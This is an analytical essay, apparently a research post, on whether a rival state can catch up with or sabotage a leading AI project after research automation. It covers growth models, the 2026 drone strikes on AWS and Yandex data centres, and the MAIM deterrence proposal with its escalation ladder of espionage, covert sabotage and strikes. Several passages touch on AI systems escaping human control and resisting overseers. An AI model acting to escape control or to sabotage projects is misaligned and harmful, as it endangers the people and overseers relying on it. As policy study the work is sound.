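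Even without access to A's models, B gains from knowing which approaches worked. Suppose B needs only half as much research as A did for each improvement that A has already made. With r = 1 or r = 0.7, B catches up on the following 1 January, a year after A automated. With r = 2, A is still almost 12 times as efficient as B on 1 October, compared with 34 times if B had to discover everything itself. A could make it harder for B to catch up by keeping its new systems for its own research and publishing nothing, but it would lose sales, and its domestic competitors might not do the same.

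Finally, A will reach the limits of software before B does. Suppose that software cannot become more than 1,000 times as efficient as it was when A automated. With r = 2, A reaches this limit at the end of October, when its software is about 380 times as efficient as B's. B closes the gap by reaching the same limit six months later.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation, described in the last section, has a gentler limit, because doublings take longer as research advances. If two identical projects automated four months apart and followed its median path, the leader would complete roughly ten doublings before its rival started, making it about a thousand times as efficient. A year after the rival started, each doubling would take more than a month, so the gap would be less than 16-fold. On these figures, a lead of a few months becomes enormous and then mostly disappears without any sabotage,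 but B is in danger from what A does while the gap is wide.

### When the rival has fewer chips

All these ways of catching up work less well if B is short of computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2, still came within months of Anthropic on AISI's tests, which suggests that followers can currently make up for much of their shortage of computing power.

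Companies with few chips would find it harder to catch up after automation, because they could no longer make up for the shortage by hiring good researchers. Delaney notes that China's lack of computing power may keep it from competing even if it has the same models as the United States. A company that steals a model gets one just as capable as the original, but with fewer chips it can run fewer copies.

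In the growth equation, if B has half as many chips as A and everything else stays as in the table, B's research runs at half the speed. With r = 0.7, A's advantage then grows instead of shrinking, from 3.4-fold on 1 July to 3.6-fold on 1 October, and slowly rises towards fivefold. With r = 1, it grows without limit. These figures cover software alone, and A also has twice as many chips to run it on. B could therefore fall permanently behind even if progress is not self-sustaining. A government could narrow the gap by pooling the chips of several companies.

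### From better software to a larger economy

A capability gap in AI threatens B only if A can turn it into power. The essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines one way to do this without force. Economies that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, so if the US and Britain both grew by 3 percent a year, the US economy would stay about eight times as large as Britain's. Davidson argues that this could change once AI and robots can do nearly all work, because a country could then use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger, so the largest economy would pull further ahead. He notes that most economists do not expect this acceleration, and he calls his conclusions tentative.

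Trade weakens this argument. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country would therefore need more than half of world output before the argument applied to it. Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share if it leads in AI, and a loose comparison with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution gives a share of about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

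The leader would also depend on trade, since no country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require steps that companies carry out in several countries. Davidson replies that if ending trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would still have more than half of what remained, and with output doubling every year or faster, it would soon make up the loss.

Davidson finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. AI systems in the United States could do the thinking, but most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere. American companies would compete to sell their AI's services to German manufacturers, for example, and others could then study the resulting robots in Germany. He concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government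 would have to block sales that its own companies want to make and shut out friendly democracies. He thinks this is most likely if the United States and its allies extend their current export controls on AI chips, or if a small group seizes power in the leading country.

Even then, building factories takes time. Davidson considers a company that has a monopoly on the best AI, owns $1 trillion of machines and buildings, and has nine months before a rival catches up. To overtake the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns, it would have to double its stock every month. He estimates that just after AI matches human workers, the stock would double about once a year. At that rate, a rival a few months behind would catch up long before the company became dominant. In a later note, he said it was more plausible that the company could overtake the rest of the world, since a software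 explosion would have made its AI much more capable by then.

A leader could also use a temporary advantage to take resources that its rivals cannot get back. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Forethought's essay suggests that a country with 90 percent of world output could claim most of the rest. It would still own those resources after its technology reached its limits and others caught up. Davidson leaves open whether a country with, say, 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of the resources available in space. If it could not, claiming them would make its existing advantage permanent without enlarging it.

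## What sabotage can achieve before and after automation

B can try to hold A back as well as catch up, but under the argument's third premise, sabotage stops working past some point. That could happen because A's defences become too good, because A's knowledge and model weights spread too widely for any attack to destroy them, or because A becomes able to retaliate so heavily that B would not dare to attack. The argument holds only if automated research brings about at least one of these changes. Otherwise the window might close before automation, or years after it, and B could not infer its deadline from the arrival of automation.

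### The same outage, early and late

Suppose B stops A's whole project for three months. If people still direct A's research, A loses three months of ordinary progress. If A has automated its research and works at ten times the old pace, it loses 30 months of ordinary progress. A successful late attack therefore seems to set A back ten times as far as an early one, which would be a reason for B to wait.

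This comparison leaves out the later effects of an early outage. If A loses three months before it automates, it automates three months late. The table uses the first example, in which A is six months ahead and automates on 1 January, and B on 1 July. The capability gap is in months of ordinary progress.

| Date | No attack | A stopped from October to December | A stopped from April to June |
|---|---|---|---|
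| 1 January | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 1 April | 33 | 3 | 33 |
| 1 July | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Both outages halve the gap on 1 July. Whenever a standstill happens, it delays all of A's later progress by the length of the standstill, so a successful late attack achieves as much by July as an early one. This contradicts the claim that only early sabotage is worthwhile.

Attacking early still has two advantages. The first is that B never faces a large gap in the spring. If B waits until April, A will already be almost three years ahead, and stopping A's research would not remove the systems A has built. A could use any it can still run to defend itself or prepare a response.

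The other advantage of attacking early is a better chance of success, if A's defences improve over time. Suppose an early attack has a 60% chance of success and a late one 20%. B would then shorten the July gap by an average of 18 months by attacking early and 6 months by waiting. The case for attacking early depends largely on how quickly the chance of success falls.

Most attacks would damage a project without stopping it, and automation makes A more vulnerable to them. Davidson and Houlden's model gives labour and computing power equal weight in research. If B destroys half the chips of a project with human researchers, the researchers remain, and research falls to about 71 percent of its previous level. An automated project also loses half its researchers, so its research falls to 50 percent.

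### What attacks on data centres have destroyed

The length of an outage depends on what the attacker hits and how easily the owner can replace it. Until recently there was little evidence about this for data centres. Doug Madory, who analyses internet traffic at the security company Infoblox, expects drone strikes that destroy data centres to become commonplace for the first time in 2026.

In early March 2026, Iran attacked Gulf data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, in retaliation for an American and Israeli military campaign. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike damaged a site in Bahrain. AWS divides each region into zones of one or more data centres so that customers can switch zones if one fails.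 In Bahrain, a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline.

Six months after the first strikes, AWS could no longer recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* counted more than 130 computing services still disrupted at the Abu Dhabi site and 140 in Bahrain, with five restored at each. Most customers suffered much less. Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026) reports that AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move elsewhere after the first strike, and that most did so before the region failed. In July, Iran claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, which TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed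 Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported without independent confirmation.

In October 2026, Ukraine struck data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that drones hit three of the company's six sites within a week and that two shut down completely. One of the sites reportedly held two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to train AI. Mint's *Decoded* places all three at the sites Ukraine hit. Later that month, Ukraine also struck data centres belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and serving the social network VKontakte.

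Yandex restored most of its important cloud services within days by moving them to its other data centres, according to *Ukraine tấn công các trung tâm dữ liệu Nga* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh. The article also cites experts who expect rebuilding to take months or even years. Sanctions make it difficult for Russia to import new equipment. The security researcher Oleg Shakirov said nobody really knows how large the damage is, in a Politico report relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 in *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*.

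MiroHost, a web hosting company in Kyiv, was better prepared. It lost its data centre to a Russian attack on 23 September, but only about one customer in 20 was affected because it had reserved spare capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Stokel-Walker gives this example in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian version of a Scientific American article.

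In all these cases, owners quickly restored whatever they had copied elsewhere, but struggled to replace machines. An AI project can easily store copies of its code and model weights in many places, so an attack on a single site is unlikely to erase its progress. Replacing tens of thousands of specialised chips is much harder than restoring those copies. A company could move its research onto the chips that serve its customers, but it would lose revenue and still have less total computing power than before.

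These attacks are limited evidence about a contest over advanced AI. Iran and Ukraine were retaliating in wars that had already begun, and neither was trying to stop a rival from automating its research. The Gulf sites were ordinary cloud facilities, and the Yandex supercomputers used Nvidia A100 chips, which went on sale in 2020. The largest AI data centres are easier targets because of their size. Each gigawatt of their capacity costs at least $50 billion, but their owners have more money to replace what they lose.

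### Delay or denial

Sabotage can deny A an advanced AI system altogether or only delay it. Delay may be enough for B if B has as many chips as A, as in the earlier example of the six-month standstill. If B has far fewer chips, it will fall behind again as soon as A resumes, so it would have to keep attacking.

David Abecassis argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that sabotage would probably achieve only delay. He wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of AI more capable than people. Developers monitor training closely, so they would probably notice interference before a training run ended and could return to the last good copy of the model. Attacks on hardware would have to reach different types of chips in many places, run by different organisations. The owners could intervene, if only by switching off the power, before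 the damage spread to most of their machines. It would also be hard to hit enough sites with missiles and drones, and using them openly could start a war.

His example of the problem is Stuxnet, malicious software that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. It damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Abecassis says it affected about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached, which fits the common estimate of roughly 1,000 out of 9,000. Iran replaced the broken machines within months. Officials in the Obama administration estimated that the wider campaign of cyberattacks had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but others doubted that the delay was nearly that long, since Iran's production of enriched uranium kept growing.

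The strikes of June 2025 did far more physical damage, but people still disagree about how long they delayed Iran's nuclear program. After nine days of Israeli attacks, the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. An early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Inspectors also lost track of about 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and bombing could not erase what Iranian scientists already knew. By March 2026 the United States and Israel were attacking Iran again.

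Among supporters of sabotage as a deterrent, Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert sabotage of an AI project to Stuxnet, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare the regime they propose to America's efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. On the evidence so far, these precedents are better support for the claim that sabotage can delay a programme than for the claim that it can prevent one from succeeding, and the delay required repeated attacks.

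Model weights are much easier to copy and hide than Iran's 400 kilograms of uranium, but AI hardware may be harder to replace than centrifuges. Iran can build its own centrifuges, whereas no country makes the most advanced AI chips without foreign suppliers. Hendrycks and Khoja say the chip supply chain is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

Blocking the supply of chips would be most useful before automation, while a project still needs more chips to keep up its pace. But if r is above 1 and experiments do not hold research back, an automated project can speed up using the chips it already has. In that case, a blockade that starts after automation would limit how many AI systems A could run but would not stop them from improving. The blockade might also hurt B if B buys from the same suppliers.

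Abecassis also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which participants play governments and companies during a race to build advanced AI. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects in secret. This slowed both projects, but he had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development. He acknowledges that this is a small sample. The results also depend on how much damage the organisers allow an attack to do, so they are better evidence of what players choose than of what an attack would do to a real data centre.

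Sabotage that slows both projects equally does not help the weaker one catch up. Suppose A and B both run at half speed. B now needs twelve months to make the progress that used to take it six, but A also moves half as fast, so the capability gap stays the same size. The gap narrows only if an attack slows A more than B's own losses slow B.

### Defences and dispersal

The case against physically protecting an AI project is strong. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long as building it on the surface, and they put the total cost at several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and adding ten times as many chips later would be close to impossible. A rival could also sabotage the site during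 construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that time and money spent on protection can't be spent on research.

The Gulf attacks have made some governments consider the expense anyway. Emirati officials have raised the possibility of underground data centres and drone defences near the sites, according to Hindustan Times. An analyst whom Stokel-Walker interviewed suggests cheaper measures, including protective screens around exposed equipment and radar, cameras and radio sensors to spot drones. However, operators usually need official permission to jam or shoot down a drone, and screens would not stop a ballistic missile.

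None of these defences depends on automated research. A project that wants to be underground when it automates has to start building years earlier, because construction would take years even if AI systems could design a better bunker within days. If A prepares early, physical defences could close B's window for sabotage before automation, but otherwise they probably won't protect A during the first year or two afterwards. Better AI might eventually make missile defence much more effective, but A would still have to manufacture and install the equipment.

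Defences against hackers and spies could improve much faster. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe five security levels, the highest of which protects against top-priority operations by the best-resourced states. They place AI companies at level two or three and think reaching four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. Automated researchers might shorten that time, and if the gap had already opened, B would be attacking with less capable AI systems.

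Automation would therefore probably weaken covert sabotage first. B could still launch a physical attack, but at a much greater risk of war. Covert interference before automation could also have effects that outlast it. Delaney suggests that if a rival hid malicious code in a project's AI systems, or merely claimed to have done so, the project might not trust those systems with military work. That would reduce the value of A's lead without slowing its research.

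A could also spread its computing power over many sites, making it less likely that B can hit everything. Delaney notes that computing power is still concentrated enough to be relatively easy to attack, but that a project might continue with distributed training, in which chips in separate places work together on one model. The effect of an attack also depends on how much A can do with the chips that survive.

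Take the two projects whose efficiency first doubles three months after they automate, and suppose B destroys nine-tenths of A's chips. The table shows how much AI work each project can run after the attack, as a multiple of what it could run on the day it automated.

| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on 1 July: A and B | 0.6 and 1 | 0.4 and 1 | 0.3 and 1 |
| Attack on 1 October: A and B | 6.8 and 2 | 0.8 and 2 | 0.5 and 2 |

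In July, the attack leaves A able to run less AI work than B, whatever the value of r. If r is 2, the same attack in October leaves A ahead, because its software has become so efficient that a tenth of its chips can do more than three times as much work as all of B's. With the two lower values of r, B is still ahead after an October attack.

In this case, automated research itself closes the window for sabotage within months. But this happens only if r is well above 1 and the surviving chips are enough for A's experiments. Uncertainty about both conditions therefore affects predictions about sabotage as much as predictions about the growth of the gap. A could also reduce the damage from an attack by spreading out its chips beforehand, which any project can do without automation.

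### Knowledge and copies

Even before automation, an attacker cannot easily destroy what a project knows, because many results are public and a company can make as many copies of its model weights as it likes. Automation might concentrate knowledge again. If AI systems did the research and the company published nothing, the latest methods might exist only on its own servers, though a careful company would still keep a backup elsewhere.

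If B destroyed most of A's data centres, A would still know how to build its best model, but it might not have enough chips to train the next one or run many copies of the current one. The spread of knowledge therefore protects A only if enough chips also survive. If r is high, the number of chips needed falls quickly.

If the weights spread to other countries, B could use them to catch up and would have less to fear from A's monopoly. But Hendrycks and colleagues also worry that a project could lose control of its own AI, which would threaten everyone. If B attacks for that reason, the spread makes matters worse, because B would have to stop every project that had a copy and the chips to develop it further.

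### Retaliation and nuclear weapons

Even before automation, B might be able to stop A but hold back because it fears the response. If A has nuclear weapons, an open attack on its territory is already extremely dangerous. Delaney thinks China might expect fierce retaliation for strikes on American soil, especially if the United States had publicly promised it. He also notes that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to a country's economy and armed forces that the victim could see an attack on it as a wider act of war.

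Automation could change B's ability to respond to A. As long as B has a secure nuclear arsenal, A has to limit its own retaliation too. A decisive strategic advantage would affect the disruption window by letting A disable that arsenal, so that it could punish sabotage as severely as it liked.

AI might weaken nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest it could find submarines under water, track mobile missile launchers, shoot down missiles launched in response to an attack, or use deception to leave an opponent unsure what was happening. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that large numbers of fast autonomous weapons might knock out command posts or the nuclear weapons themselves. Neither paper shows that any of these methods would work well enough to disarm a major nuclear power.

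Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear forces. Governments can keep their nuclear command systems physically separate from other networks, which makes them hard to disable by cyberattack. An attempt to block missile launchers with swarms of small drones would probably miss some of them. The attacker would also have to finish before its rival noticed and launched. If the rival had 600 warheads and the attacker disabled 95 percent of them, 30 would be left, enough to destroy many of the attacker's cities. The attack would have to be close to perfect, and the attacker could not test it beforehand.

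Industrial limits strengthen his argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied how earlier general-purpose technologies affected military power and thought a country was unlikely to turn advances in AI into military dominance quickly. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics would limit their production. After an intelligence explosion, A could design a missile shield in a week and still need years to build it.

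The argument is weaker for later systems. If A's lead kept growing, A would have time to combine several methods, build the equipment and look for new approaches. Delaney's reasoning therefore suggests that the window for retaliation-free sabotage stays open for some time after automation, but it does not establish how long. That depends on manufacturing as well as on r, so a government that watched only A's research could badly misjudge it.

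Nuclear weapons also reduce B's need to attack. If B's arsenal still works after A builds superintelligence, A cannot conquer B without risking its own cities, and B may be able to wait and catch up. Delaney argues that even a country strong enough to defeat its rival might decide the remaining risk was not worth taking. But B could still lose a great deal without being conquered. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how a state could subdue others with non-nuclear weapons, for example a cyberweapon that destroys critical infrastructure, while their nuclear arsenals stayed intact. B would then have to decide whether keeping its influence was worth a nuclear war.

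B cannot be sure when its arsenal has become vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a country's mere impression that an opponent can find and destroy its nuclear weapons could undermine deterrence, because the country would take ambiguous signs of an attack more seriously. B might therefore conclude, long before A could disarm it, that its window was closing.

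## The proposal of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using B's ability to sabotage A as a deterrent. If A knows that B can and will wreck A's project once it looks too dangerous, A may never bid for a monopoly, and B would then not have to attack. They call the proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither of two nuclear powers can attack the other without being destroyed itself. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, a critique of the proposal, the three hoped to fill the gap left by the lack of a modern deterrent comparable to MAD.

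### Two ways to lose

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if state A builds a superintelligence, state B's survival is at risk whether or not A keeps control of it.

If A keeps control, it can develop weapons faster than B can respond. Hendrycks and Khoja consider this speed more important than any single weapon, such as a better missile shield. A could promise to use its system only for peaceful purposes, but B would have no way to hold A to the promise. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt, for example, that American assurances would comfort Russia.

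If A loses control, everyone is in danger, including A's allies. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is especially likely during an intelligence recursion, because there would be very little human oversight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares people trying to control a superintelligence that is determined to thwart them with small children trying to control an adult. It concludes that people could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent.

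B therefore has a motive to interfere whether or not it believes that people can control superintelligence, provided it expects A's project to succeed and to result in either a large capability gap or a loss of control. If B expects to remain a close second and trusts A's systems to stay obedient, the dilemma gives it no reason to attack.

The two dangers also call for different kinds of interference. To avoid domination, B only has to keep the gap small. Stealing A's model weights would do that, which is why a reader replying to the article by Wildeford and Delaney counts it as sabotage. But theft would not stop A from losing control. To prevent that, B has to halt the project before its systems can resist, even if B's own systems are exactly as good as A's.

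### Why the authors call it the default

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default regime because they think the conditions for it already exist. States can spy on and sabotage AI projects fairly easily, while protecting a project takes years and a lot of money. A state that bids for a monopoly can therefore expect a rival to disable its project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this threat could restrain states without a treaty, as long as governments recognise the situation they are in.

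Vulnerability alone does not restrain anyone, though. Wildeford and Delaney describe two further conditions, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival. China has to prefer the risk of war to American domination, and the United States has to prefer giving up some AI development to a war with China. Only if both conditions hold would the two countries settle into a peace in which each limits its own AI projects. The vulnerability of American data centres does not guarantee the second condition. They add that an American government might refuse to negotiate, even if negotiating were wise, because opponents would call it giving in to blackmail.

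They also complain that the paper does not make clear whether it predicts this regime or recommends it. The reply beneath their article concedes the point and offers a reading that includes both. On this reading, AI projects currently need huge concentrations of computing power, which states can watch and cripple, and the recommendation is that states preserve that vulnerability when technology starts to erode it.

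The essay by Hendrycks and Khoja, which Khoja thinks perhaps makes the case better than the original paper, uses the word "default" differently. Its default is "unstructured preemption", in which states attack each other's projects without shared rules or warnings, and careful policy could turn this into MAIM. This version is easier to defend, because a motive for sabotage does not by itself produce a stable standoff. It is also more demanding, since governments would have to build the deterrent together before the first attacks. The original paper states explicitly that it is not a call to attack, and Hendrycks and colleagues write in a newsletter summary that the threat of sabotage could be enough.

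### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a series of increasingly hostile steps that one state can take against another. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one with five steps.

The lowest step is espionage, in which intelligence agencies find out what a rival's project is doing and where it is weak. This does no damage, but the later steps depend on it, because a state has to know which project to target and how advanced it is. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies and military cyber units do such work against rivals even when little is at stake, so they could prepare without first being persuaded that superintelligence is near.

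Covert sabotage is the next step up from espionage. Insiders or hackers degrade the project, ideally without its owner realising that anyone has interfered. The owner may blame poor results on an ordinary fault.

If covert methods fail, a state can launch an overt cyberattack on a data centre or the services that keep it running. This can stop work quickly, but the owner will know that someone attacked.

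The fourth rung is a physical strike on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states would probably not need to go this far, and they want governments to improve their cyber capabilities as an alternative to bombing.

The most severe step is wider hostilities, in which a state threatens targets unrelated to AI or escalates along paths that already exist between armed rivals.

Higher rungs are harder to hide and more likely to lead to war, so B would prefer the lowest rung that works. This makes the middle of the ladder important. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that better surveillance might make covert sabotage impractical. If projects also learned to resist cyberattacks, MAIM would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which they call dangerously unstable. Automated research would probably strengthen A's defences against hackers before its defences against missiles,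 so B could lose the safer options just as the gap began to widen.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat of a strike would be credible in ordinary circumstances. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either country might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it otherwise expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage. This would be most likely if the rival's AI systems were evidently going through an intelligence explosion.

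### When the sabotage would come

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state seeking a monopoly must assume that competitors will sabotage its project "before it nears completion". Completion here means superintelligence, so the threat still applies after AI systems take over the research.

The remaining time could pass quickly, though. In their example of a recursion, 10,000 fast copies of an AI researcher fit a decade of AI development into a year. If B needs three months to confirm that A has started a recursion and another month to agree on a response, A will by then have made 40 months of progress at the ordinary pace. On the considerably slower median path in Davidson and Houlden's simulation, A would have made roughly 18 months of progress.

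Even in the faster case, B would act with two-thirds of the year left, so under MAIM sabotage can wait until after automation. But sabotage must still work during the recursion, and B must notice the recursion early. "Superintelligence Strategy" therefore calls for states to treat a recursion as a red line, which raises the question of whether a rival could see one begin.

The threat of physical strikes also has a timing problem. If Rendall and colleagues are right, B's threat becomes most believable once an intelligence explosion is evident, but A needs to believe it earlier, while still deciding whether to start.

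### Measures to keep the standoff stable

Nuclear rivals found that they had to work to maintain deterrence. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want states to preserve their mutual vulnerability in AI, and they propose measures to address different ways the standoff could break down.

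| Measure | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| States explain the rungs of the ladder to one another in advance | A government mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war |
| Companies build large data centres far from cities | A strike on a data centre kills large numbers of civilians |
| States agree not to harden their data centres | A rival concludes that it must attack before the defences are finished |
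| Inspectors check what data centres are doing | A rival attacks a harmless project because it lacks information |
| States hold off-switches jointly | A rival has no way to stop a dangerous project except by attacking it |

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests, as a speculative idea, that AI systems could inspect a project on site and report only whether it complied with the agreed limits. A state would hesitate to admit human inspectors, who might learn commercial or military secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja add the option of verifying where chips are located. They argue that states will not accept such intrusions without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would provide one, because a government that let inspectors in could reassure rivals who might otherwise attack.

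"Superintelligence Strategy" also proposes keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue governments, since warnings and agreed escalation ladders do little to restrain actors who don't care about the consequences. Wildeford and Delaney mention the option of separating the infrastructure for developing AI from the data centres that serve customers. B could then attack A's research without shutting down hospitals or banks that rely on the same company.

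Some of these measures have side effects. Moving data centres away from cities saves lives if a strike happens, but it also makes a strike easier to order. That may help deterrence by making B's threat more credible, while raising the chance that B carries it out. Hardening is also difficult to define, because security that protects a company's models from criminals and spies also protects them from a government that wants to sabotage them. The paper recommends better security against theft by rogue actors.

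The leader could also choose the opposite policy. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects, harden its data centres and hide its progress, so that China wouldn't know when or where to strike. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines, and it would leave the United States a chance of winning outright. The reply beneath their article calls the promise of massive retaliation "effective hardening", because it could protect a project without physical defences. A state that expects to win the race gives up a great deal by accepting MAIM, so it may not agree.

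### Why the standoff would be temporary

MAIM is meant to gain time. Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold off dangerous projects "for some years", until states can move to a regime that relies more on verification than on spying and sabotage. The original paper's conclusion describes a future slow intelligence recursion under human supervision. MAIM is therefore not a permanent ban on automated research. Under the proposal, states might eventually allow a version of the activity they now want to deter.

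There are also technical reasons to expect the standoff to end. It works best while advanced AI needs enormous data centres that a rival can find and damage. The reply to Wildeford and Delaney lists several changes that could undermine the standoff, including AI development that needs less centralised computing power and projects that are harder to spy on. An intelligence recursion would cause some of these changes, since its purpose is to get more from the same chips. States could agree to keep their computing power in a few visible places, but each would need to check that the others had done so.

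MAIM therefore gives states time to develop verification, but it also needs some verification to work well. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with each state's own spies and saboteurs and add inspections later. They report early but promising progress on verification technology. Their plan still depends on states starting to cooperate before AI projects become less vulnerable to sabotage.

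### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack with harm that outweighs whatever the attacker gains. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment. MAIM is what they call deterrence by denial, because a state threatens to make its rival's attempt fail while the rival is still building the dangerous system.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work and argue that MAIM does not share them in the same way.

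| Feature | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | A nuclear launch is unmistakable | AI improves gradually, and no single step clearly calls for a response |
| Visibility | A state can see missiles coming in time to react | A project may be hidden, and rivals may misjudge how capable its systems are |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could imitate the methods of another country |
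| Ability to respond after a first strike | Enough nuclear weapons survive | Nobody knows what future AI attacks would leave intact |
| Success of the response | The attacker cannot intercept it | Sabotage may fail, and owners can rebuild or move their work |
| Control over the weapon | Nuclear weapons do nothing until someone launches them | An AI system might escape human control |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know how the standoff works | Governments do not yet think in these terms |

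They judge that MAIM clearly lacks the red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they are unsure about the other three. On visibility, Rendall and colleagues add that states can count missiles and aircraft but not AI capabilities, and that the tests measuring those capabilities are often unreliable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these criticisms apply the wrong standard to MAIM. MAD depends on retaliation, whereas a state that follows MAIM disables a rival's project as soon as it sees an imminent threat. The state does not need to survive an attack first, and the rival does not need to know who sabotaged the project, because the risk of losing it can deter the rival whoever is responsible. They add that MAD has lasted even though its own assumptions have been strained in practice.

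Their reply overcomes the objection about surviving a first strike. It also changes the significance of the point about control, since the danger that A loses control of its AI is one of B's motives for acting. But a state that plans to act beforehand depends even more on detecting the threat and on its sabotage working. The reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article accepts that limited visibility and doubts about success make MAIM less stable than MAD. According to that reply, neither is a serious problem while AI companies have poor security and there are few leading data centres, but both will probably need attention later.

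Attribution also matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge. They want states to use early, limited sabotage to tell a rival that it has crossed a line. The rival must notice the sabotage for this to work, and must know who did it before it can negotiate. If it mistakes the damage for a software fault, the sabotage may delay its project but will not deter anyone.

A can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore judge even the third rung too dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that vague threats can deter, citing similar warnings by American generals and the fact that no rival has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack. If they are right, the same warnings might also deter a rival from attacking the power supply of an American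 AI project.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr pointed out another weakness of a threat of denial in an early commentary on the paper. A state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or is successfully sabotaged. If A thinks B's sabotage has a 70 percent chance of success, continuing gives A a 30 percent chance of a monopoly, while stopping gives it none. Unless the attempt harms A in other ways, continuing is the better choice.

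Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the attempt would bring such costs. A would have to spend heavily on protection, and ignoring warnings and refusing inspections would convince its rivals that it was hostile, which would justify harsher measures against it. They add that MAIM could still be useful if A pressed on, because threats aimed at an intelligence recursion might push A towards safer methods. But the harsher measures work by punishment. Near the top of the escalation ladder, MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence, and it again matters who attacked and whether a threat is believable.

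### Earlier and later versions

The idea of attacking data centres to prevent superintelligence is older than MAIM. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) traces it to a 2023 article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders. He called for an international agreement to halt frontier AI development and said that its members should be willing to destroy a "rogue datacenter" by airstrike. In his version, force would back up a treaty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to threaten sabotage first and negotiate afterwards. Both versions assume that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and stop it in time.

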